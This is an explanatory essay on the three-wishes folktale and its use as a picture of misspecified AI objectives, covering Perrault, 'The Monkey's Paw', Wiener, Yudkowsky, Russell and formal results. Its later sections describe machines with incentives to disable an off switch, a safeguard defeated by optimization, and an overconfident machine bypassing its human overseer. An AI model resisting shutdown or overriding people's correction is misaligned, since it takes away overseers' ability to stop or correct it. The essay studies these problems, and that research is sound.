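# The three-wishes folktale and its use as a picture of misspecified AI objectives

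## The folktale and the three ways its wishes fail

"The Wishes" is a folktale about poor people who receive a few wishes, usually three, and end up about where they began. In the form most readers know, somebody hungry idly wishes for a sausage, a quarrel follows, the sausage ends up on somebody's nose, and the last wish removes it. Folklorists class the story as ATU 750A in the Aarne-Thompson-Uther (ATU) catalogue of *tale types*, which are plots that turn up in many independent versions. Writers on machines have used three-wishes stories since the mathematician Norbert Wiener did so in 1949, and writers on artificial intelligence still do, because the stories resemble a problem with giving a machine instructions. An AI system's *objective* is the goal or score that people build, train or tell it to achieve. An objective is *misspecified* if the system can fully achieve it without bringing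 about what the objective's author wanted. A wish that comes true but does the wisher no good looks like a small example of the same problem. How close the resemblance is depends on what goes wrong with the wishes, which varies between tellings.

The catalogue is only a loose guide to the tale. Uther (2024), in *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition*, admits a plot as a type if at least three ethnic groups tell it or if it has lasted a long time. He adds that a type description can show a tale's structure but not its meaning. The older Aarne-Thompson entry for 750A, which duchas.ie's *Innéacs de sheanscéalta idirnáisiúnta* reproduces, does not include the sausage. In that entry, Christ and Peter grant "three good wishes" to a poor peasant who took them in, and "three evil wishes" to a rich one.

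The foolish couple appear more clearly in the index of motifs, the smaller elements that make up tales. In *Motif-index of folk-literature*, Thompson (1955) lists "Three foolish wishes" as motif J2071, with a one-line explanation: "Three wishes will be granted: used up foolishly." He put it under "Absurd short-sightedness" in his chapter on fools, not in the chapter's separate division for "Literal fools", which has a heading for literal obedience. This classification places the fault with the wisher, not with a granter (the being or object that fulfils the wish) that takes words too literally.

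### Perrault's version

The most famous telling is "Les Souhaits ridicules" ("The Ridiculous Wishes"), a verse tale by the French writer Charles Perrault, who also published "Cinderella" and "Puss in Boots". *Foolish Wishes* (Ashliman, 2002) prints it in English. A poor woodcutter complains in the forest that the gods never listen to his wishes. Jupiter appears with his thunderbolts, and the terrified man begs him to forget what he said. Jupiter instead promises to grant in full the first three wishes the woodcutter utters, whatever they are, and advises him to think carefully, since his happiness depends on it.

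At home his wife Fanny has plenty of plans for the money, but she suggests they wait until tomorrow to make a wish. They open a bottle and sit by the fire. The woodcutter admires the embers and says he wishes they had a black pudding to toast. One wriggles out of the hearth. Fanny, who had been thinking of kingdoms and pearls, berates him at length. He nearly wishes himself a widower but doesn't say it. Then he loses his temper and wishes aloud that the pudding hung from the end of her nose, and it does.

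He has one wish left. He is about to wish to be a king when he pictures the queen beside him with a yard of black pudding for a nose. He asks Fanny whether she would rather be a queen with that nose or a peasant with her own face. She chooses her own face, and he uses the wish to remove the pudding.

Perrault's tale was first printed in the magazine *Le Mercure Galant* in November 1693, according to Andrew Lang, who edited Perrault's *Popular Tales* in 1888. Many reference pages wrongly date it to 1697, the year of Perrault's prose collection, *Histoires ou contes du temps passé*. Perrault published a small volume in 1694 that joined the tale to his two other verse tales, "Griselidis" and "Peau d'Ane" ("Donkey-Skin"), and another edition came out in 1695. Lang had seen neither of these Paris editions and relied on an earlier bibliographer, André Lefèvre. But Fischer (2020), in *Souhaites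 Ridicules*, catalogues the 1695 volume, which is already labelled the fourth edition, and Thomas Bodkin's introduction to *The Fairy Tales of Charles Perrault* (1922) also gives 1695 for the joint volume. The Story Museum lists the 1693 and 1694 printings but also includes the 1697 book, which conflicts with Lang's account because that book collected the prose tales and this one is in verse.

### What other tellers change

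*Van Aladdin tot Zwaan kleef aan. Lexicon van sprookjes* (Dekker, van der Kooi and Meder, 1997), a Dutch dictionary of fairy tales, gives Perrault's version as the first with the sausage on the nose. The quarrel over wishes is much older. In a tale the poet Marie de France told around 1170, a dwarf grants a man three wishes, and the man foolishly gives two of them to his wife. At dinner a bone sticks in her throat, and she wishes her husband had a snipe's beak so that he could pull it out. He angrily wishes a beak on her too, and the third wish has to put everything right.

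After Perrault the sausage is nearly standard, and tellers mostly vary who says what. In the Swedish version in Ashliman's collection, the wife has only sour milk and hard crusts for her husband's supper, and she makes the first wish by sighing for the sausage she saw at a neighbour's. He then wishes it onto her nose. The Estonian couple get three days to decide and a warning not to wish for unnecessary things. They sit in the corner thinking for three days, and then the wife remarks over the soup that a sausage would improve it.

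In the Hungarian version, the fairy grants three wishes to the wife alone, and she makes both of the bad ones. When her husband knocks over the frying pan while lighting his pipe, she wishes the sausage onto his nose, and it hangs down to his toes. They argue at length about the last wish, because she still wants two heifers, horses and a sucking pig, and he refuses to let her cut the sausage off. In Joseph Jacobs's English version, the husband also ends up with the pudding on his nose. His wife says it "isn't so very unsightly", but he quickly wishes it off and they eat it for supper. In an Irish oral version in duchas.ie's *School* pages, a woman wishes for a tinker's tin dish, her husband wishes it stuck in her throat to keep her quiet, and they go home with only a penny dish.

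According to its subtitle, Ashliman's collection includes other stories about foolish wishes besides those of type 750A, but he does not mark which are which. He links to W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" and prints a tale from the *Thousand and One Nights* in which a man learns that heaven will grant him three prayers. On his wife's advice, he asks God to "greaten" his penis. It becomes as big as a column, so that he can neither sit nor stand. He prays, "rid me of this thing", and it vanishes altogether. His third prayer restores what he had at the start. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of 'The Three Wishes'* (2018) describes a close parallel in the *Book of the Seven Sages*, which it calls a ninth-century Persian book. There the husband's second wish is to be rid of everything that embarrasses him, with the same result.

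In the *Panchatantra*, an Indian story collection, a weaver gets one wish from a spirit in return for sparing its tree. He doesn't choose hastily. His friend the barber recommends a kingdom, but his wife argues that kings never rest, and that with a second head and two more arms he could weave two cloths at once, one to pay for necessities and one for everything else. He asks for exactly that and gets it. As he walks home, the townspeople take him for a demon and beat him to death. Dekker and colleagues count this as an early version of 750A, though it has neither three wishes nor a quarrel.

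Another plot, the one in the old catalogue entry, has a good host and a bad one. Dekker and colleagues treat it as the other main branch of the type. In their count, it is the more common branch in the southern part of the Dutch-speaking area, while the foolish couple dominate in the north. They open with a version from Limburg, in which Our Lord promises a poor woman that whatever she starts doing first, she will keep doing all day. She starts counting her money, and it multiplies. A miserly farmer gets the same promise and plans to count his money too, but he goes to the toilet first and has to sit there for the rest of the day.

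The Grimms' tale no. 87, "The Poor Man and the Rich Man", combines the story of the two hosts with the three wishes. The poor man wishes for eternal bliss, then for health and daily bread for himself and his wife, and can't think of a third wish until God suggests a new house. The rich man wants time to consider, but his horse annoys him and he wishes it dead. As he drags the saddle home, he wishes his wife were sitting on it, and he has to use his third wish to get her off. Bechstein's *The Three Wishes* also begins with God disguised as an infirm old man, who asks a rich man for a little food and a place to sleep and is jeered at.

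### Sorting the failures

Wishes in these tellings fail in three ways. A *wasted wish* is used on something trivial, often because someone makes a remark they did not mean as a wish. A *literal grant* fulfils a wish as worded but violates the wisher's unstated conditions. A *self-cancelling wish* undoes the effect of an earlier one.

A rough way to tell a wasted wish from a literal grant is to ask what the wisher would change afterwards. The man in the *Nights*, whose wish was granted literally, would add a few words about size, while Perrault's woodcutter, who wasted his, would take back his whole wish about the pudding.

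| Telling | Wasted wish | Literal grant | Self-cancelling wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrault, Swedish, Estonian, English | the sausage or pudding; the nose | none | frees the nose |
| Hungarian | the sausage; the nose | none | returns the sausage to the pan |
| Marie de France | the wife's beak | the husband's beak | removes both beaks |
| *Thousand and One Nights* | none | "greaten"; "rid me" | restores the organ |
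| *Panchatantra* | none | the second head and arms | none available |
| Grimm 87, the rich man | the dead horse; the wife on the saddle | none | frees the wife |

Some of these classifications are debatable. "Rid me" is an attempt at a self-cancelling wish, which fails because the words cover more than the man meant. The Hungarian wife's wish for a sausage is not quite a slip of the tongue, since her husband has just told her to try wishing for something, but she gives it little thought because she thinks the fairy was making a fool of him. A granter who carries out a curse could also be said to misread a figure of speech. That mistake is about what kind of sentence the curse is, since the wording about the nose is clear and is followed exactly.

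In the sausage tales, the granter gets the content of the wish right. The woodcutter asks for a black pudding and a good one arrives. The Hungarian sausage comes closest to overshooting, since it is long enough to fence in the garden, but the couple are delighted with it. The granter's mistake is to treat a passing remark, or a curse, as a decision. Jupiter had promised to grant whatever wishes the man *uttered*, and the man's unspoken thought about becoming a widower had no effect.

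The granters don't consistently take wishes literally either. Just before the fatal wish, Perrault's woodcutter calls down a plague on his wife, at least in the English translation, and no plague comes. The Estonian husband wants the Evil One to seize his wife and stick the sausage on her nose, but only the sausage part happens. Jacobs's fairy promises three wishes to the woodman, yet his wife's curse counts as one of them. The storytellers bend the rules to get the sausage onto a nose. Jacobs wonders whether the fairy tricked the man into forgetting his wishes, but there is little other suspicion of a malicious granter in these versions.

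Someone who misspecifies an AI's objective means to set one but leaves something out. This describes the husband in the *Nights* and the weaver fairly well, but it fits the man by the fire poorly, because he did not mean to ask for anything.

In Grimm 87, the poor man's wish for "eternal bliss" is very vague, but it does him no harm because God does not look for a bad way to fulfil it. God even helps him when he runs out of ideas. The rich man also receives his wishes from God, on the same terms, but he comes to grief by swearing at his horse, which more careful wording of his wishes would not have prevented.

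### The morals the tellers draw

The tellers' own lessons have little to do with how the wishes are worded. Perrault, in Fischer's summary, concludes that few men can make good use of the gifts heaven offers. Dekker and colleagues find two morals in the tales of the foolish couple: quarrelling spouses gain nothing or harm themselves, and people should be content with their station, since the poor cannot cope with a sudden chance of riches. The Hungarian couple learn the first moral. They stop quarrelling, work hard, and in time get their heifers, horses and pig anyway. The Estonian narrator warns that anyone who does not seize unexpected luck at once will lose it forever. This advice fits the story poorly and is nearly the opposite of Jupiter's. The seventeenth-century Dutch poet Aernout van Overbeke, who recorded a version with hosts, remarked that Catholics had invented the fable to punish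 greed.

Wives get much of the blame. Dekker and colleagues note this bias, and say that the woman usually, though not always, ruins the couple's chances with a stupid wish or a hasty reaction. In the six sausage tales in Ashliman's collection, however, husbands speak six of the twelve wasted wishes and wives speak the other six. In Perrault's version the husband speaks both, after his wife has sensibly proposed waiting until morning, but the narrator still jokes that the pudding would be useful for stopping her talking.

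The narrator in the *Nights* blames the loss of the man's wishes on "the lack of wit in the woman". She suggested the first prayer, but when it went wrong she told him to ask heaven to make the thing smaller, and he prayed to be rid of it instead. The third prayer, which worked, used her wording, "as it was".

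## How three wishes became an argument about machines

Norbert Wiener drew a lesson from wish stories that few of their tellers had. He worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 *The New York Times* invited him to write about the coming machine age, but the article never ran. According to *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013), the Sunday editor disliked the first draft and asked for another, then wanted the first one back to combine the two. Wiener, who was travelling in Mexico and had left his copy in his office, gave up on the project. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, came across the second draft in MIT's archives in December 2012, and the *Times* published excerpts the following May.

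In the excerpts that Markoff chose, Wiener mostly discusses computers and factories that need hardly any workers. Near the end he warns that machines will do what we ask, "and not what we ought to ask them to do". He thinks folk tales such as "The Monkey's Paw" are a far better guide to this problem than sociology books. He also has a separate worry that any independence people give a machine that learns is a chance for it to defy them, and he compares this to letting a genie out of its bottle when it may not be friendly.

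### "The Monkey's Paw"

Wiener chose W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story from 1902, rather than the sausage tale. A sergeant-major back from India shows an elderly couple a dried monkey's paw. A holy man has given it the power to grant three wishes to each of three owners, to show the folly of defying fate. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. The sergeant-major was the second and won't talk about what happened to him. He tries to burn the paw, but his host rescues it and wishes for £200.

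Soon afterwards an official from the factory where the couple's son works comes to the door. The son has died in the machinery, and the company admits no responsibility but offers his parents £200. At the mother's urging, the father wishes the son back. That night something knocks at the door, and the father uses the last wish to send it away.

The reviewer Editor Eric sees the usual pattern of the wish tales in "The Monkey's Paw", with a third wish that prevents the misery the second would have caused. The ending is much worse than in Perrault's tale, because the couple lose their son in exchange for £200, whereas Perrault's couple lose only their chance of riches.

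### Wiener's changing use of the story

Wiener returned to the paw several times over the next fifteen years. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) lists simple truths that children learn from fairy tales. One is that a person who gets three wishes must be very careful what to wish for. Another is that a fisherman who keeps asking heaven for favours on his wife's behalf will end up where he started. Wiener complains that Americans have plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He describes an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano but cared about its mechanism and not its music.

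The familiar wording of this passage comes from the book's second edition, published in 1954. Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, notes that this edition differs significantly from the first. Wiener later cited the 1950 edition for his discussion of magic tales, so it probably contained some version of the passage. He seems to have been working from memory, since the 1954 text gives the sum as £100.

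In that edition Wiener distinguishes two types of machine. A decision-making machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw. It is "completely literal-minded", and people should study its rules before relying on it. A machine that can learn is like the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as its owners would have. If the designers of a learning chess machine don't build in the rules of chess as fixed constraints, he warns, it may turn without notice into one that does something else entirely.

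By 1961 Wiener had changed his view. In the second edition of *Cybernetics*, his best-known book, he retells the same stories but concludes that learning machines are "also literal-minded". A checkers program that A. L. Samuel wrote at IBM probably contributed to the change. Wiener describes such programs as improving by adjusting the weights they give to pieces, mobility and other factors, according to which weights go with won games. After 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the person who had programmed them. But what counted as a win never changed, because this kind of learning makes a machine better at reaching its goal without changing the goal.

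Wiener worried most about the use of machines in nuclear war. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he points out that nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. Programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what a country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. More generally, he writes that when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose, the results will be unsatisfactory if one has not fully explained that purpose to the other. He thought people should be especially careful about the purpose they gave a machine if they could not interfere with it once it had started.

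Wiener gave his fullest version in 1964 in *God and Golem, Inc*, where he writes that magic is dangerous because it is "singularly literal-minded". Someone who asks for £200 without specifying that his son must not die for it will get £200 whether the son lives or dies. Likewise, a machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if this exterminates its own side, unless the definition of victory includes survival. Wiener adds that people had always had an incomplete view of their own purposes, but had previously lacked the technical means to do much harm with it.

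The tale of the fisherman and the genie, from the *Thousand and One Nights*, fits Wiener's other worry, about machines that defy their owners. His 1960 article lists it among stories about literal-minded magic, but the genie has vowed to kill the man who frees him, and no wording of a request would have changed his mind.

### Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump

The other text that AI writers often cite is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. It describes three kinds of genie: those you can safely tell to do what you *should* wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. Yudkowsky's example of an unsafe genie is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that can reset time when the wrong outcome occurs, so its user only experiences a history that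 was not reset.

The user sets a reset probability for each possible outcome. If it is 99% for a coin landing heads and 1% for tails, heads survives one time in 100 and tails 99 times in 100, so the odds go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. In general, an outcome *x* with ordinary probability *P*(*x*) and reset probability *r*(*x*) has a new probability proportional to *P*(*x*) × (1 − *r*(*x*)). To get as much of something as possible, the user gives larger amounts lower reset probabilities. In Yudkowsky's example of a machine that spits out money, the reset probability is 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which makes $100 ten times as likely to survive.

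An elderly woman is inside a burning building. Her child uses a wheelchair and can't go in after her, but has an Outcome Pump. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the child identifies the mother with a photograph and makes the probability of a reset fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air.

Suppose that firefighters are ordinarily a thousand times as likely to carry her out as the gas main is to explode. Under the formula, the explosion becomes the more likely result only if the extra distance makes it more than a thousand times as likely as the rescue to survive the resets. If the slope is too gentle for that, rescue by the firefighters remains more likely.

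If the child tries again and rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Each added condition prevents one bad outcome but leaves others possible. Besides her survival, the child would want her to be free of burns and trauma, and would accept the death of the family dog to save her but not the death of another person. Yudkowsky then asks harder questions, such as whether saving her life would be worth losing every copy of a Bach fugue.

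He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks a finite description would cover all of a person's judgments, but it would be extremely long. A safe genie would have to share those judgments already, in which case nobody would need to make a wish. In a 2024 note, he adds that the essay is about how complex human values are, not about whether an AI could understand them.

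Neither author mentions Perrault or the folktale type, ATU 750A. Wiener names Jacobs, Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and the *Nights* in his passages on magic, while Yudkowsky names no tale in his essay. They seem to have taken from the tradition the general idea of a dangerous wish and, in Wiener's case, one modern horror story.

### The argument in four premises

Wiener and Yudkowsky make roughly the same argument. Neither set it out in numbered premises or tested it on the tales, so the list and comparison below are not theirs.

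1. A request omits conditions that the wisher holds.
2. The granter acts on the request alone.
3. The granter is powerful enough to reach outcomes that break those conditions.
4. The wisher cannot step in before the harm happens.

If all four premises are true, a wisher can get what he asked for with consequences he would not have accepted. The premises don't establish how likely this is. That depends on how many of the ways to fulfil the request would break a condition, and on how the granter chooses among them.

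"The Monkey's Paw" fits well. When the father wishes for money, he does not say that his son must live, and when he wishes his son back, he does not say in what state. The paw can arrange a fatal accident and raise the dead. The parents can't step in, because they learn of the death and the money from the same visitor. The second premise is more doubtful, because the holy man made the paw to teach people a lesson. It may be choosing a cruel way to fulfil the wish, whereas a merely literal-minded granter would be indifferent. Wiener mentions the holy man's purpose but doesn't consider this possibility.

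The tale from the *Nights* that Ashliman prints also fits. The man sets no limit on size in his first prayer and doesn't ask for the original back in his second, and God can certainly fulfil both. The second premise holds only because God, who presumably knows what the man means, does not act on that knowledge. The man has no time to prevent either result, but his third prayer reverses the damage.

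Perrault's tale fits the first premise badly, because the woodcutter's words leave nothing out and he did not mean them as wishes. Although one could call the need to mean a wish an unstated condition, extra wording could not have helped, because he did not know he was making a wish. He needed Jupiter to ask whether he was sure before granting it. The fourth premise is also weak here, since he can remove the pudding as soon as he sees the result.

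### The dispute over fault

Most tellers blame the wisher. Interesting Literature does too, calling the couple "flawed and silly human beings". It finds the moral in the husband's closing words, that people should wish for nothing and either be content or improve their lot themselves. If the fault is foolishness, prudence would help, and it probably would have in Perrault's tale, where the wife had already suggested waiting until the next day.

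Wiener also puts much of the blame on people. In the 1949 draft he says that people with great power are more likely to use it stupidly than intelligently. In *God and Golem* he suspects that some want machines to make dangerous decisions so that they can avoid responsibility. His advice in *Cybernetics* to ask for "what we really want and not for what we think we want" is still a call for prudence, though a very demanding one.

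Yudkowsky thinks no amount of careful drafting would be enough. He opens his essay with a wish for immortality from the "Open-Source Wish Project", a project he considers futile. The wisher asks for a body that heals three standard deviations faster than average, with no disabling illness for more than ten days in a row or fifteen in any year. The same difficulty would arise with the paw. If the father had asked for £200 *and* his son's safety, the money could have come as compensation for his wife's death.

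Wiener came close to this conclusion when he discussed machine translation. He observed that the rules of a game define winning, which gives a learning machine a clear standard, but nobody has such a definition of a good translation. He thought the standard could come from either a complete set of rules or some agency that can judge the results without them. With a judge, the wisher would not have to list everything in advance, but the machine would depend on how good the judge was.

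One objection is that people leave things out of their requests all the time and it rarely matters. Someone who goes out to buy milk for a friend doesn't need to be told not to steal it. On this view, the omission is harmless, and the trouble in the stories comes from a strange granter.

Yudkowsky accepts the point about people. A person asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building may help or may pretend not to hear, but would never think of blowing up the building. He argues that this is why the request seems safer than it is. The speaker doesn't notice how many terrible plans the listener rules out unprompted, and a granter without their shared background won't rule them out.

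Yudkowsky takes his evidence from biology. Some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, they got cannibalism instead, especially of immature females. Yudkowsky says the biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves. The case shows that a selection process can find a route its designers overlooked, but a granter may not work like natural selection. The reply to the objection is only as strong as the claim that a particular granter lacks the background.

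Even people don't always supply what a wisher leaves out. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener extends his warning to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he calls machines of flesh and blood. Their members may share all the background needed to understand a request, but he argues that an organisation that uses them as "cogs and levers and rods" will be as dangerous as a machine made of metal. A granter must therefore understand what the wisher left out and also act on that understanding.

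## How granting a wish differs from maximizing an objective

The granters in most of the sausage tales don't try to find out what the wisher really wants, but they do little damage because they stop once they have granted the wish. Perrault's woodcutter wishes for a black pudding and gets one, which completes that wish. Many AI systems instead work by *optimization*, searching for the actions that score highest on an objective. If the objective is to have as much pudding as possible, another pudding always raises the score, so the system is never done.

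Wiener's 1960 article gives the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from the unsalable bottles it makes before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The closest famous wish story is King Midas's, because Midas asks for a rule (everything he touches turns to gold) rather than a single thing.

Asking for a fixed amount doesn't make a request safe. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" asks for £200 and gets exactly £200, but the harm comes from how the paw obtains it. Maximizing adds a separate danger because the system keeps going after the person has enough, and uses up other things to do so.

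### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described this danger in a reply to *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier argued that the fear of machines taking over repeats old religious ideas, and that people should worry about devices that can do physical harm, such as small armed drones, whatever controls them. According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, Russell answered that he was worried about machines that are very good at making decisions but have an objective that doesn't quite match what people value, rather than about "spooky emergent consciousness".

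Suppose a system controls *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them. Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He called this "essentially the old story of the genie in the lamp".

Optimizing an objective often, but not always, changes variables left out of it. Optimization gives a system a reason to change such a variable only if the change helps with the objective. It usually does help when everything draws on the same limited supply of time, money or materials.

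In an invented example, a person has twelve units of effort to divide between food, savings and rest. The true value of a division is ln(food) + ln(savings) + ln(rest), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of anything is worth less than the one before. The person asks a machine to maximize ln(food) + ln(savings) and forgets to mention rest.

| Food, savings, rest | Stated objective | True value |
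|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4 (four units idle) | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |

At first the machine only puts idle effort to use, and both columns rise until the division reaches (4, 4, 4), which is the best possible one. After that, the machine can only get more food and savings by taking effort away from rest. True value returns to its starting level when rest drops to about half a unit, and it falls without limit as rest approaches zero. Someone who checked the machine halfway would have been pleased with it, even though the later loss can be far larger than the early gain.

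By the end, the stated objective can rise very little. Its upper limit, with six units each for food and savings, is 3.58. Going from 3.55 to that limit would add only 0.03 and destroy everything the person has.

### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that this kind of loss is unavoidable under certain conditions. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but a constraint limits which combinations are possible. The person gives a machine an objective that includes fewer than *L* of these attributes, and the machine maximizes it.

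They first show that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute it was not told about is at its minimum. If the person still had more than the minimum amount of rest, the machine could take a little of it and use the effort for food. That would raise the stated objective, so the state would not be final. This makes Russell's remark precise, but it doesn't yet show that the person is worse off.

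Their main theorem has two conditions. The first is that, for any level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as *u* is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, a machine maximizing any objective that leaves something out will eventually bring utility down to any level *u*, however low. The first condition is also necessary. Without it, a machine could maximize some incomplete objective while repeatedly returning to states at least as good as some fixed level.

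The example with food and rest meets these conditions if each good is measured by its logarithm. It would no longer meet them if a unit of food could fully replace a unit of rest. True value would then be the sum of the three goods, and replacing all of the person's rest with food would not lower it. The example would also fail the conditions if the logarithms stayed but a law guaranteed the person one unit of rest. The machine would then end at (5.5, 5.5, 1), where true value is 3.41, which is worse than the best division but better than the starting point.

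Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. In their simulation, total utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly, whichever two of these attributes the objective includes.

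The theorem assumes a machine that can run forever on one fixed objective, with nothing to protect what the objective omits. The paper also considers a machine that leaves every unmentioned attribute as it was, in which case gains on a suitable stated objective are real gains. In the food example, rest would stay at 4 and the machine would stop at the best division. But the machine would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it, which the authors expect to remain difficult.

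The person can also revise the objective as the state changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint the increase uses up. In the food example this is 1 divided by the current amount. At (2, 2, 4) the sensitivities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so the objective should mention food and savings for now. At (4, 4, 4) all three are equal, and it is time to stop. An objective that mentions the most sensitive attributes is sure to help as long as the state stays close enough to where it was when the objective was chosen.

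This guarantee holds only if the machine is efficient, taking from rest only what it can use for food or savings. A wasteful machine might destroy a lot of rest for a tiny gain in food. With the worst such machine, the best policy is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

Another approach is to make the machine optimize less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among several works that discuss limiting optimization power to reduce the risks of misspecified objectives. In the food example, a machine that stopped at 90% of the maximum score would leave the person with a true value of 3.90, which is close to the best. One that stopped at 99% would leave 2.00, which is worse than doing nothing. Someone who has forgotten about rest can't know which percentage is safe.

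### What it takes to undo a wish

People in the tales can often use their last wish to repair the damage. Russell thinks a highly competent machine, combined with people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly, is enough for catastrophe. This is why, he writes in *If We Succeed* (2022), "our third wish is always to undo the first two wishes".

The third wish undoes the first two in only some versions of the tale. In Marie de France's version and the one from the *Nights*, it restores what the people had at the start. In the sausage tales, the last wish undoes only the second. The Grimms' rich man doesn't get his horse back, and in "The Monkey's Paw" the son stays dead.

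A wisher can undo a wish only if he is alive, has noticed the harm and has another wish left. The harm must also be reversible, and the granter must not resist. The weaver in the *Panchatantra* had only one wish and would not have lived to use a second. The parents in "The Monkey's Paw" had wishes left but could not get their son back as he was. None of the granters resists, and Jupiter takes the pudding off Fanny's nose as readily as he put it there.

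For a machine, having a wish left over means that someone can still change its objective or stop it. Wiener thought that people normally get what they want by comparing their progress with what they expected at each stage, and that they can turn back in time because "the feedback goes through us". The danger is much greater if the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He would not have wanted to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over the steering when it headed for a tree.

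Being able to turn a machine off doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to do it. Wiener warns that when a machine handles information faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles but can't stand up because he gets no signals from them about his position. In Goethe's poem, the sorcerer's apprentice has forgotten the spell that stops the broom. Wiener points out that if the boy had needed to look it up in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

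The model in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell has the same requirement. Revising the objective works only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks on it. Otherwise the world may leave the range of states in which the current objective is safe before the person checks again. They add that the machine must not interfere with the person's ability to revise the objective.

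### The Regret Button

The Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's essay has an Emergency Regret Button. Its makers have set the pump so that pressing the button almost certainly resets time. This is supposed to steer the pump away from anything that would upset its user enough to press it. The user in the story can't remember ever having pressed it. After an explosion throws his mother into the air, he starts to reach for the button, but a burning beam falls on him before he can press it.

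The pump's resets remove nearly all the histories in which someone presses the button, without any intent to defend the pump. The remaining histories include some in which the user is happy and some in which he can't reach the button. Once the building has exploded, a user who could press the button almost certainly would, so in most of the surviving histories something stops him. The makers wanted a user with no regrets, but the condition they built in was only that the button not be pressed, so the safeguard's own objective was misspecified too.

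Giving the press a better score may not be enough. If a machine scores higher when someone switches it off, it has an incentive to get itself switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses an earlier attempt by Nate Soares and colleagues to adjust an objective so that the machine would accept being switched off and otherwise behave normally. At best, the machine became indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

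### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, proposes dropping the fixed objective and having a machine pursue what people want while remaining uncertain what that is. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn 2016), he says that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want", but is not the final truth about it. A robot built this way would have asked Midas whether he meant his food, drink and relatives too, and suggested that he point at the things he wanted turned to gold. The same principle would help Perrault's couple, because a curse in the middle of a quarrel is weak evidence that a man wants a pudding on his wife's nose.

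The off-switch game tests whether a machine of this kind would let people stop it. The machine is considering an action whose value to a person it doesn't know. It can act without consulting the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the machine waits and the person knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6. That is 6 points better than not acting at all, which is the next best choice.

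Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always chooses correctly, and that it is strictly better if the machine also thinks the action could be either good or bad. The makers of the Outcome Pump gave the press itself a good or bad score, but nobody has to do this in the game. The machine treats a press as evidence that the action would have been worse than doing nothing, and since it is trying to help the person, it has no reason to prevent the press.

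A machine has a reason to wait for a person's decision only if it is uncertain whether its action is good and expects the person's choice to depend on whether it is. If the machine can't learn anything more about the action, it may as well use the average value, −2, and switch itself off. Waiting also has no advantage if the machine expects the person to be equally likely to switch it off whether the action is good or bad.

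The advantage also disappears if the person judges badly enough. Suppose she makes the right choice with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 14*q* − 8, which is better than switching off only if she is right more than about 57% of the time. If the machine is instead 95% sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 8.5 on average, and she has to be right more than about 90% of the time for waiting to be better. If it is completely sure, waiting is at best as good as acting, and is worse if there is any chance she will make a mistake. An overconfident machine would therefore bypass a fairly sensible person, even when the machine is wrong about the action.

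Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting is

*σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

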